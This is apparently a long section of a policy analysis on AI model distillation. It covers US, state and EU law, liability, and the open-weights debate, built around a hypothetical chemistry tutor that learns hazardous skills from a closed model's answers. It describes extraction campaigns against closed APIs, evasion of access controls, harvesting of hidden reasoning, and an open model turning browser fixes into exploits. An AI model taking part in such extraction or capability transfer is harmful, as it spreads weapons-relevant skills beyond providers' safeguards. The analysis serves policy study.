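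Congress's main proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. As introduced on April 15, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The distiller must also have evaded access controls, used fraudulent or unauthorized credentials, or broken a contract term that forbids training on the model's outputs. The government can infer the distiller's purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries, or from how well their timing fits another model's development.

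The bill would require the government to identify foreign distillers within 180 days and publish a list of them. The government would also have to identify foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to get around a provider's location restrictions. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to put distillers and account suppliers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. The president could also choose to freeze the distillers' and suppliers' American property.

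These penalties apply only to foreigners. The bill covers companies in China and Russia, and any other foreign person who carries out an extraction attack on an American-owned model. If the firm in the example were French, it could be put on the list for breaking the provider's ban on training, even though it gave its real name and paid its bills. The firm is American, so the bill wouldn't apply to it, though it might have broken other laws.

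The definition also doesn't depend on whether the resulting model is dangerous. A foreign laboratory that trained a harmless spreadsheet assistant without permission would have carried out an attack. The bill expressly excludes training that the provider authorized, even if it produces a chemical-weapons assistant. The bill places no duties on the closed provider or the base developer. The provider may report attacks, but it doesn't have to guard its API or find out what other models can learn from its answers.

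The bill would also do little about a student model that is already public. A laboratory on the Entity List would have trouble buying American technology, but people could keep using the weights it had released. Just Security notes that controls on named companies also can't easily stop other laboratories from learning from those weights. IAPS proposed barring federal agencies from using models made by companies the government identifies, with exemptions for national security and research. This would protect the agencies but leave everyone else free to use them.

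The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on April 22, after moving most of its duties from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had cleared three measures for the final defence package, but all three concern chips and chipmaking equipment. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

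### Would these rules burden lawful open models?

The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports the bill's aim and thinks existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably too weak to stop industrial-scale extraction. But it wants changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes the main objection, which is that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. Critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to make the government publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists.

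This objection is persuasive against the contract test. A university laboratory in Canada that trained a small open model on a commercial model's answers could count as an attacker, although people in the field commonly accept that practice. The objection is weaker against the bill's other two tests, since honest researchers rarely need forged identities.

American users of open models could suffer too. Just Security points out that freezing a Chinese laboratory's property would raise hard questions for American firms that built products on its open-weight models, even under a permissive licence. Cloud companies and hosting platforms would have to screen customers for links to listed companies. Just Security still favours using these powers, but with exemptions and time for firms to adjust.

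Narrowing the bill as its critics suggest would make it fairer but no better as a safety law. The narrower bill wouldn't cover a distiller with one honest account, such as the one in the chemistry tutor case. That is acceptable for a law against fraud by foreign competitors, provided some other law deals with dangerous student models.

### What Washington has done since April

The US administration has been cautious about punishing specific distillers. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

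The American government has gone further in restricting computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences intended to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Unlike a rule on publishing weights, the restriction can also slow a laboratory that keeps its student model private. But it would hardly affect anyone who retrains an existing base model on ten thousand answers, because that takes very little computing power.

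Closed providers may eventually get a federal standard to follow. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, two members of the House introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on October 22. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. Providers could ignore the standards without penalty, but they could still matter in a lawsuit, because courts often consider industry standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. The bill went to a House committee and sets no deadline for writing the standards.

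### Contracts that forbid training

H.R. 8283 relies partly on the providers' own contracts. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Companies tolerate distillation for smaller and less advanced systems, but unauthorized distillation to replicate a leading model violates their terms, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

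Providers depend on contracts because their other claims are uncertain. American copyright protects human authorship, so an answer a model wrote by itself probably has no copyright, and OpenAI's terms assign whatever rights exist in the output to the customer. LawAI, a legal research institute, questions the common assumption that distillation is theft. A contract avoids this uncertainty because a customer can promise not to do something the law would otherwise allow.

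These promises not to build competing models protect the provider's business and protect the public only incidentally. Someone who trains a weapons assistant for private use isn't obviously competing with OpenAI, while someone who publishes a safe, cheap chatbot clearly is. The provider can also waive the term for a partner or decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. If it sues, it can recover its own losses, but people injured with the student model's help aren't parties to the contract and usually can't enforce it. The promise also doesn't bind people who download the student model or a company that buys saved conversations from a data vendor.

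In the chemistry tutor case, the provider might sue the firm for building a competing model. Its complaint would be the same even if nobody had misused the student model.

A provider's terms could instead let customers train on its outputs on condition that they test the student model for hazardous skills before publishing it. Some developers of base models already have terms about harm. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 forbids using the model to develop chemical weapons, and anyone who redistributes a modified version must pass the licence on. Such terms might deter a careless business but are unlikely to deter someone planning an attack. Many other base models are released under the Apache licence, which has no such restriction.

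### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents.

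The law counts later fine-tuning towards the $10^{26}$ total, which might seem to bring in anyone who modifies a large model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or plan to use, that much computing power. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. One pass through the 9.7 million tokens in the chemistry dataset would then take

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (9.7 \times 10^{6}) \approx 4 \times 10^{18}$$

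operations, about one 25-millionth of the threshold. The small firm is nowhere near it.

The base model may be exempt as well. Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A developer of a base model this size would have duties under that law only for other, larger models.

SB 53 probably covers the closed provider. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon. It is unsettled whether that includes help that passes through a student model. The law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model made no material contribution. Most of the student's gain in the chemistry experiment depended on Claude's answers,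 so a regulator could reasonably call the teacher model's contribution material. But the provider writes its own framework, and it could comply with one that barely mentions distillation.

New York's RAISE Act originally addressed distillation directly. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a model made by distilling a frontier model, if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

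The act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The clause could therefore stop a large company from avoiding the law by releasing a distilled version of its own model, but it wouldn't have reached a small firm that distilled another developer's. The chemistry tutor also wouldn't have met the definition, since improving in one subject doesn't give a student capabilities similar to its teacher's.

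New York amended the act in 2026 to bring it close to SB 53, which has no distillation clause. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, which passed the state senate in May, as functionally the same as both laws except that it requires outside audits. The Illinois bill also applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Even if New York's final wording keeps some version of the distillation clause, the small firm spends and earns far too little for the law to apply.

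### The European Union's rule for modifiers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on any company that provides a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes such risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, open or closed, must also test and secure them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

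Someone who modifies another company's model may become a provider too. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Even then, the modifier's duties generally cover only the modification.

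A third of Llama's training computation is about $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly 500,000 times what the small firm used. If a modifier can't find out how much computation the original model took, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure, which for a model without systemic risk is a third of $10^{23}$. That is still about 8,000 times what the firm used.

The Commission counts the computation used to make synthetic data, so the computation the closed model used to generate its answers would presumably count too. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the closed model used a trillion parameters, its answers would add about $1.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which would still leave the small firm about 90,000 times below the threshold for Llama.

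Counting synthetic data could matter much more in an industrial campaign. Suppose someone trained the same base on 400 billion tokens, Lambert's upper estimate for the February campaigns against Claude. The training alone would use 8 percent of the threshold computation, and including the computation the teacher used to generate the data would raise that to 46 percent. The distiller would have trouble calculating the second figure because closed providers seldom reveal how large their models are.

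The Commission has good reason to set the threshold high, because thousands of people fine-tune open models, mostly for harmless purposes, and few could manage the paperwork required of a model provider. But computing power is a bad measure of what distillation adds, as the chemistry experiment shows. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could treat a smaller modification as significant if it added a dangerous skill. It would help if the Commission said so openly and named a few hazardous fields in which modifiers must test their models, however little computing power they used.

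A laboratory that distils a closed model into its own base can't rely on this rule, because it is the provider of the whole model. If the student model's total computation exceeds $10^{25}$ operations, the laboratory must assess it for systemic risk before releasing it in Europe. The AI Act therefore deals better with a disputed case like Kimi K3 than with the chemistry tutor.

The EU AI Act provides the best legal support so far for making closed providers consider what other models can learn from their models' answers. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from the models' development, release or use. Collecting a model's answers to train another model is a use. The relevant article doesn't mention distillation, but the European Commission could interpret it to cover the practice without new legislation. The Commission has been able to fine providers of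 general-purpose models since August 2026.

### Who compensates the victims

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive may, because it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to bring it into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

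The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who uploads a model as a hobby would therefore be exempt. The small firm probably wouldn't be if it published the tutor to attract customers to a paid version. It also couldn't leave all the liability with the base developer, because a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer itself.

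The victims would still have to show that the tutor was defective. They could argue that people are entitled to expect a chemistry tutor not to help make weapons, and that the firm should have foreseen this use. The firm would reply that the tutor taught chemistry accurately and that a criminal abused it. If the tutor was defective, the criminal's involvement would not by itself reduce the firm's liability. No court has yet decided whether a capability that appeals to criminals is a defect in a language model.

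A claim against the base developer would be harder. If the developer published the weights as part of its business, the open-source exemption wouldn't protect it, but it could argue that the defect didn't exist when it released them. The closed provider has a stronger defence, because its software gave correct answers to harmless questions and the directive's preamble makes clear that information is not a product.

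American victims would mostly have to rely on state law. They could claim that the firm was negligent in publishing the tutor without testing it, but this would be harder to win because a criminal freely chose to carry out the attack. The firm would probably not be criminally liable. A federal statute forbids teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way.

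A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would change this by putting a duty of care on AI developers and making them liable for harm their systems cause. According to Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, a business that substantially modified a product would count as a developer, and if two businesses both contributed to the harm, victims could recover the full amount from either. The small firm would then face a much clearer claim.

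In September, senators were negotiating a separate draft that combined a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the new Congress may start again with different bills.

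### Who owes what for the chemistry tutor

| Party | Existing duties | What no law clearly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | In Europe, documentation and copyright duties, with a risk assessment if the base passes the systemic-risk threshold | Testing a smaller base after training on a stronger model's outputs |
| Closed provider | In California, and from January in New York, a published safety framework; in Europe, a systemic-risk assessment | Measuring or limiting what its answers can teach another model |
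| Small firm | Its contract with the provider; perhaps compensation to victims | Testing the student before publishing it |
| Hosting site | In Europe, acting on illegal content once it knows about it | Testing the models that people upload |
| Misuser | Criminal penalties and compensation | Nothing relevant |

The hosting site's duty comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act gives the site little reason to remove the tutor, because a model that can explain hazardous chemistry isn't clearly illegal content.

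The most serious gap comes when the small firm publishes its student model. Only the firm has the finished model at that point, and it could test the model in an afternoon, but no rule aimed at AI developers requires it to. The threat of a lawsuit gives the firm some reason to run the test, but a small firm may not know the risk exists and may have too little money to pay the victims.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) also finds it unclear who is accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model and it then causes harm. For the tutor, the answer would depend on whether a court considers the student model defective or the firm negligent, and the court would decide only after the attack.

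A modest rule could require anyone who trains a model on a stronger model's answers in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity to run a standard test before publishing it and compare the result with the original base model's. A government institute could supply the test for free and keep the hazardous questions on its own servers. The firm would have to submit its model and wait for a score, a far smaller burden than the full duties of a model provider. Distillers who planned to do harm would ignore the rule, but it would catch a firm that had made its chemistry tutor dangerous without realising it.

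## Whether distillation weakens the case for restricting open weights or for trusting closed APIs

In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The chipmaker Nvidia organised a letter against new restrictions on open weights. Nearly 150 companies signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*. Anthropic did not sign it, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), denied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had ever wanted a ban.

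Both sides of the dispute over restricting open weights can cite distillation as evidence. If closed models' answers already spread dangerous skills, withholding weights may achieve little, but closed services are also less safe than their providers suggest.

### Whether restricting weights would achieve little

The argument against restricting open weights runs as follows:

1. A closed model's ordinary answers can teach another model a dangerous skill.
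2. Providers can't stop determined people from collecting those answers.
3. Anyone who has the answers can train a model on them.
4. Therefore, restricting open weights would prevent little of the danger.

The chemistry experiment gives the first premise some support, and the providers' own reports of harvesting support the second. The third premise assumes that the distiller already has a capable base model. The argument works for Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which train their own and could distil Claude even if nobody had ever published any weights. It also works for a state with enough chips to do the same.

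This argument fails for a small group that depends on downloaded models. By the estimates in the previous section, training Llama 3.3 70B took about 1.5 million times as much computation as retraining it on the chemistry answers, so a group that can easily afford the retraining could not have built the model itself.

Gomes, who opposes restricting open weights without providing alternatives, gives figures on how few organisations can build a capable base model. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent, and most countries can't train a leading model. Gomes infers that these countries need open weights. But if honest organisations can't get a capable base model any other way, most criminal ones can't either, so withholding weights would affect both. Gomes accepts that the equalising potential of open weights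 is inseparable from their security risks.

The best reply is that small groups already have plenty of base models. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and no law can recall the copies people have downloaded. The Llama results also showed that a better teacher can make an old base more dangerous. Restricting new releases would therefore limit how good the available bases become, but it wouldn't remove any of them.

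How much that matters depends on how far an old base holds a student back. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares Qwen models of different sizes that all learned from DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Easier mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher, DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 97.3% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 94.3% |
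| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 83.9% |

Even the smallest student did fairly well on the easier mathematics, but only the larger one came close to the teacher on the harder tests. Restricting open weights would do more to limit skills that need a better base model than skills that existing base models can already learn. It may come too late for some skills. Zhang notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model in August 2025 on a test of practical troubleshooting in hazardous biology.

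Restricting only the largest models would mainly affect organisations that can afford to retrain such a model but not to build one. The protection would also be temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year.

### Where users go when developers withhold models

The "open-weight paradox" that gives Gomes's paper its title is a different objection, mentioned earlier: restrictions may push users towards channels with less oversight.

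The evidence is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that people evade restrictions on hardware. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but employees who use public chatbots at work are very different from a group that wants to build a weapons assistant. Neither example shows what would happen if developers stopped publishing capable base models.

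Gomes also concedes that if governments combined restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, more of the activity would stay where someone could audit it. The paradox is therefore an argument against restricting weights without offering an alternative. A university that needs a capable chemistry model could use a supervised service, though it would lose the independence of having its own copy.

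Gomes's preferred solution is to keep weights open and build controls into AI chips, starting with a tamper-resistant record of every training run above a certain size. This would catch a laboratory training a large new base model, but probably not a small group retraining an old one. Gomes says elsewhere that the most dangerous modifications need negligible computing power. A threshold low enough to cover the chemistry run would also cover a huge number of harmless runs, and many chips already in use would keep no record.

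Supporters of restriction don't have to want a general ban either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers share more capable models under suitable conditions, and withhold or limit them when there is a credible threat of misuse. According to Zhang, government bodies recognise restricting frontier open-weight releases as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but nobody has set out clear steps for deciding when to use it. The matter may be urgent because, as Casper and colleagues observe, closed developers say their models are approaching critical risk thresholds, which suggests that open-weight models could soon cross them.

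Distillation strengthens the case for restricting open weights when the concern is small groups, because a base model that looks harmless on release day may be the one thing they lack. It weakens the case when the concern is a laboratory with its own base model, and tiered rules for publishing weights would need to be combined with other measures.

### Whether closed APIs deserve less trust

The opposing argument is about what a provider achieves by keeping its weights private:

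1. People trust closed models partly because the provider controls who can use their capabilities, and how.
2. A closed model's ordinary answers can teach some of those capabilities to a model the provider doesn't control.
3. The provider can't recall answers it has already sold.
4. Therefore, keeping the weights private earns less trust than it would if nobody could distil the model.

This argument is sound, but it supports only a modest conclusion. Companies spend heavily to stop people stealing their weights, and CNAS points out that distillers get round those defences without touching the weights. A provider therefore claims too much if it advertises secure weights as proof that it has contained a dangerous skill. But it can still supervise its own service, which the developer of an open base model can't do for downloaded copies.

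The argument also applies much more to some closed models than to others. A provider can sell a model to anyone, offer it only to vetted customers, or keep it for its own staff. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers, which would make it hard for smaller rivals to keep up through distillation. In mid-2026, for example, more than 100 American institutions had access to Anthropic's Mythos model while the public had to wait for Fable, according to *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a newsletter by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Distilling Mythos would have been much harder than distilling a model on general sale.

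Limiting access leaves a powerful technology in a few hands, which is a serious drawback. A closed service that everyone can use avoids some of that concentration but gives distillers more opportunity to collect outputs for training. Providers that want credit for both wide access and tight containment have to show that their defences work even when access is wide.

### Whether selling outputs is a slow way of selling weights

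Some people go further and say selling a model's outputs is practically the same as selling its weights, apart from a delay of about four months. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the estimated delay depends on how one converts points into time.

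The delay also varies with the skill:

| Estimate | Skill | Open-weight models' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The third estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also reports that the delay had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That suggests open models were catching up in cybersecurity, although Epoch AI's later figure for a newer model is no shorter. The two groups used different tests, so the difference between their figures is weak evidence of a trend.

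Strong general benchmark results can also overstate a model's dangerous skills. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) observed that only ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. Yet in October, Epoch AI ranked Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model in cybersecurity and put it 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Amodei's estimate therefore held up fairly well for cyber capabilities.

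None of these figures shows that distillation caused open models to catch up. Epoch AI describes three ways a developer with less computing power can keep pace: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and training on stronger models' outputs. Copying methods can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. If a new training run takes three months, a developer that quickly copied a new method could finish about four months behind without ever prompting a closed model.

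Epoch AI thinks distillation is still the most convincing of the three explanations. It guesses, on what it calls patchy evidence, that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the computing power a developer needs by several times. But Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation cut the two companies' needs by a factor of three, for example, they would still be at more than a threefold disadvantage. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation alone can produce strong reasoning, because developers usually also need to train models through large-scale trial and error.

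How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends partly on which companies choose to publish their weights. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a hosted service, and it scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the same month, scored 151.6. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, open-weight models would probably have moved closer to the frontier immediately, without any new distillation.

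The Indian Express reports that researchers found that, on certain prompts, K3's output was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of two American models, but they too cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

Even if distillation explained the whole delay, selling outputs would differ from selling weights in more than timing, because someone who buys outputs still has to train a student model. The provider can also stop selling outputs at any time, which may leave the distiller with an incomplete dataset. Selling outputs is most like selling weights when the buyer is a rich laboratory that has already collected all the data it needs.

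### What a delay is worth to defenders

A delay of a few months can be very useful if defenders can finish their work in that time. Let $L$ be the number of months between a closed model gaining a dangerous skill and an open-weight model matching it. Let $D$ be the number of months defenders need to prepare. The period in which anyone can run the open model before the defences are ready is

$$E = \max(0,\ D - L).$$

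If defenders need six months to repair the software a new model could attack, a four-month delay leaves them exposed for two months, while a seven-month delay leaves no exposure. But if they need three years to build better systems for detecting outbreaks, extending the delay from four months to seven only shortens the exposure from 32 months to 29. The same delay therefore helps far more against cyberattacks than against biological attacks. This calculation overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that defenders start on the first day and that nobody misuses the closed model in the meantime.

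Defenders also have to get their fixes to users. In an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's collection, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The published fixes in effect revealed where the flaws were. If defenders use early access to a strong model to find hundreds of flaws, then publish the fixes long before they ship them, they could leave users less safe for a while.

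The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the shorter gap gives cyber defenders less time to prepare. Mowshowitz argues more generally that it is bad for attackers and defenders to have the same model, and worse only if the attackers have a better one. This seems right when an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability and a defender has to fix them all. Open models also help defenders, especially small organisations that can't get vetted access to a closed one, but they would still be safer if they got that help before the attackers did.

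### Where each policy binds

Restricting weights and tightening APIs affect different distillers. In the table below, a policy "binds" a distiller if it blocks something the distiller would otherwise do, or makes it much harder.

| Distiller | Restrict new open weights | Tighten APIs | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group that can't train a base | Binds on better bases, but the group keeps the old ones | Binds weakly, because a few thousand harmless questions are hard to notice | Binds most, leaving an old base and poorer answers |
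| Laboratory that publishes its students | Binds on publication if the law reaches the laboratory, but not on training | Binds on large campaigns | Slows training and keeps the student from downloaders |
| Laboratory or state that keeps its students private | Hardly binds | Binds on large campaigns | Adds little to tightening APIs |

Restricting weights and tightening APIs can't replace each other, because they work best against different groups. Restricting weights works best against the group that providers are least likely to detect, while tightening APIs works best against large laboratories, which don't need anyone else's weights but have to collect a great many answers.

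The rows are linked because a small group may next build on a student model that a large laboratory has published. A rule that kept the laboratory from publishing would therefore also limit the small group. Likewise, a laboratory that keeps its own student private may still learn from students that others publish.

The ban that US officials reportedly considered would restrict almost nobody in the table. It would stop American companies from using Chinese weights, but criminals could still download them and Chinese laboratories could still distill. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects thinks the ban would hurt Western academics and small companies, because widely used American replacements would take at least six months to build. Amodei also thinks such a ban would do nothing about his main fear, that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful models. He calls it "irrelevant" to that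 danger whether the state publishes them.

He instead proposes keeping advanced chips from Chinese AI companies, banning "industrial-scale distillation operations", and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes his view that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but not level with them. Chip controls may therefore matter more than either policy in the table against a state that trains in private, because they also slow the training it does without distillation.

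Tightening API access might backfire in the long run. Lambert relays investor Kevin Xu's argument that Chinese companies that rely on distillation may never learn how to take the lead, and that cutting them off could force them to learn. This is speculative, and it concerns which country is ahead more than whether anyone misuses a student model. But if it is right, a provider that stops distillers will eventually face rivals whose progress it can no longer slow.

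### Zuckerberg's defence of distillation

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends both open weights and distillation in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, 2026. He argues that all AI models derive from human knowledge, that open-source developers depend on models learning from other models, and that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He says the United States won't be able to lead if it restricts distillation.

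This has some force as an argument about fairness, especially against companies that trained their own models on other people's writing. It doesn't show that distillation is safe. If everyone may learn from the output they can see, the provider has to be more careful about what that output includes. Zuckerberg's principle also doesn't obviously protect people who use tricks to extract hidden reasoning through an API, since the provider didn't intend them to observe it.

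His wider argument is that making capable models widely available balances power. If only one person had a superhumanly capable lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everybody had one, justice would improve. He expects the same in cybersecurity, where widely available models would help people repair every system. The analogy is much weaker for biology, because knowing how to design a pathogen doesn't provide a vaccine against it, and the attacker may need far less time than the people who have to make and distribute one.

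Zuckerberg acknowledges that there are few precedents for judging biological and chemical risks. He wants governments to focus on controlling dangerous materials and speeding up cures, and says society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge. Controlling materials is sensible whatever happens to open weights, but waiting for harmful examples is a poor plan because nobody can reverse an open release.

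Zuckerberg also accepts that timing matters. Meta's essay calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" in the AI industry, and proposes that laboratories give the government partly trained versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems early. If two months matter that much to a company, a few months should also help a hospital's security team. Zuckerberg's proposal gives the government a head start without delaying public releases, but organisations outside government would have less time than under a staged release.

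### What each side concedes

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Meta's open models undercut closed rivals without hurting its advertising business, and Nvidia benefits when many small developers need chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its preferred rules would favour companies that already have a lot of computing power. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* suggests that Anthropic's real motive is control of the technology. That suspicion is a reason to check Anthropic's evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong.

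The pressure group Fight for the Future (2026) judged Zuckerberg's argument for open source separately from his motives. It called his essay self-serving and said the group had worked to destroy Meta's business model, but it agreed with him about open source because it fears that a few powerful people will control AI. Its lawyer, Matt Lane, called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" before saying that he was right on this point (Fortune, 2026).

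OpenAI signed the letter defending distillation after accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. The two positions can be compatible, because a company can defend permitted distillation and object to fraud. The letter itself says that governments should deal with unlawful distillation through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI company isnt advocating for ban*. OpenAI would be inconsistent only if it objected to rivals doing what it claims the right to do itself.

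A provider that says other models can learn dangerous skills from its outputs concedes that its API is part of the hazard. Anthropic has said this about Claude, so it can't fairly treat the danger as beginning when another company publishes weights. Its call for safety tests on both open and closed models is consistent with that concession, provided the tests of closed models also measure what other models can learn from their answers.

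Open developers face a similar choice. Moonshot denies that K3 came from distillation. If that denial is true, K3's abilities came mainly from Moonshot's own base and training, and Moonshot can't pass responsibility for them to Anthropic. A developer that says distillation adds a great deal avoids that conclusion, but it must accept that a safety test of its base as released will miss much of what the base can become. Zuckerberg is in this position when he says that American open models need distillation to lead.

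The same applies to critics of Anthropic. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. The accusation would be fair if a crackdown on industrial-scale fraud spread to ordinary research. But if distillation is what makes open models good, then closed APIs supply much of their ability, perhaps including some that is dangerous.

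Both sides can legitimately avoid these concessions. A provider could believe that its answers teach programming well but little about weapons, and an open developer could believe the same about what its model learned. Each would then need results for the particular skill in question.
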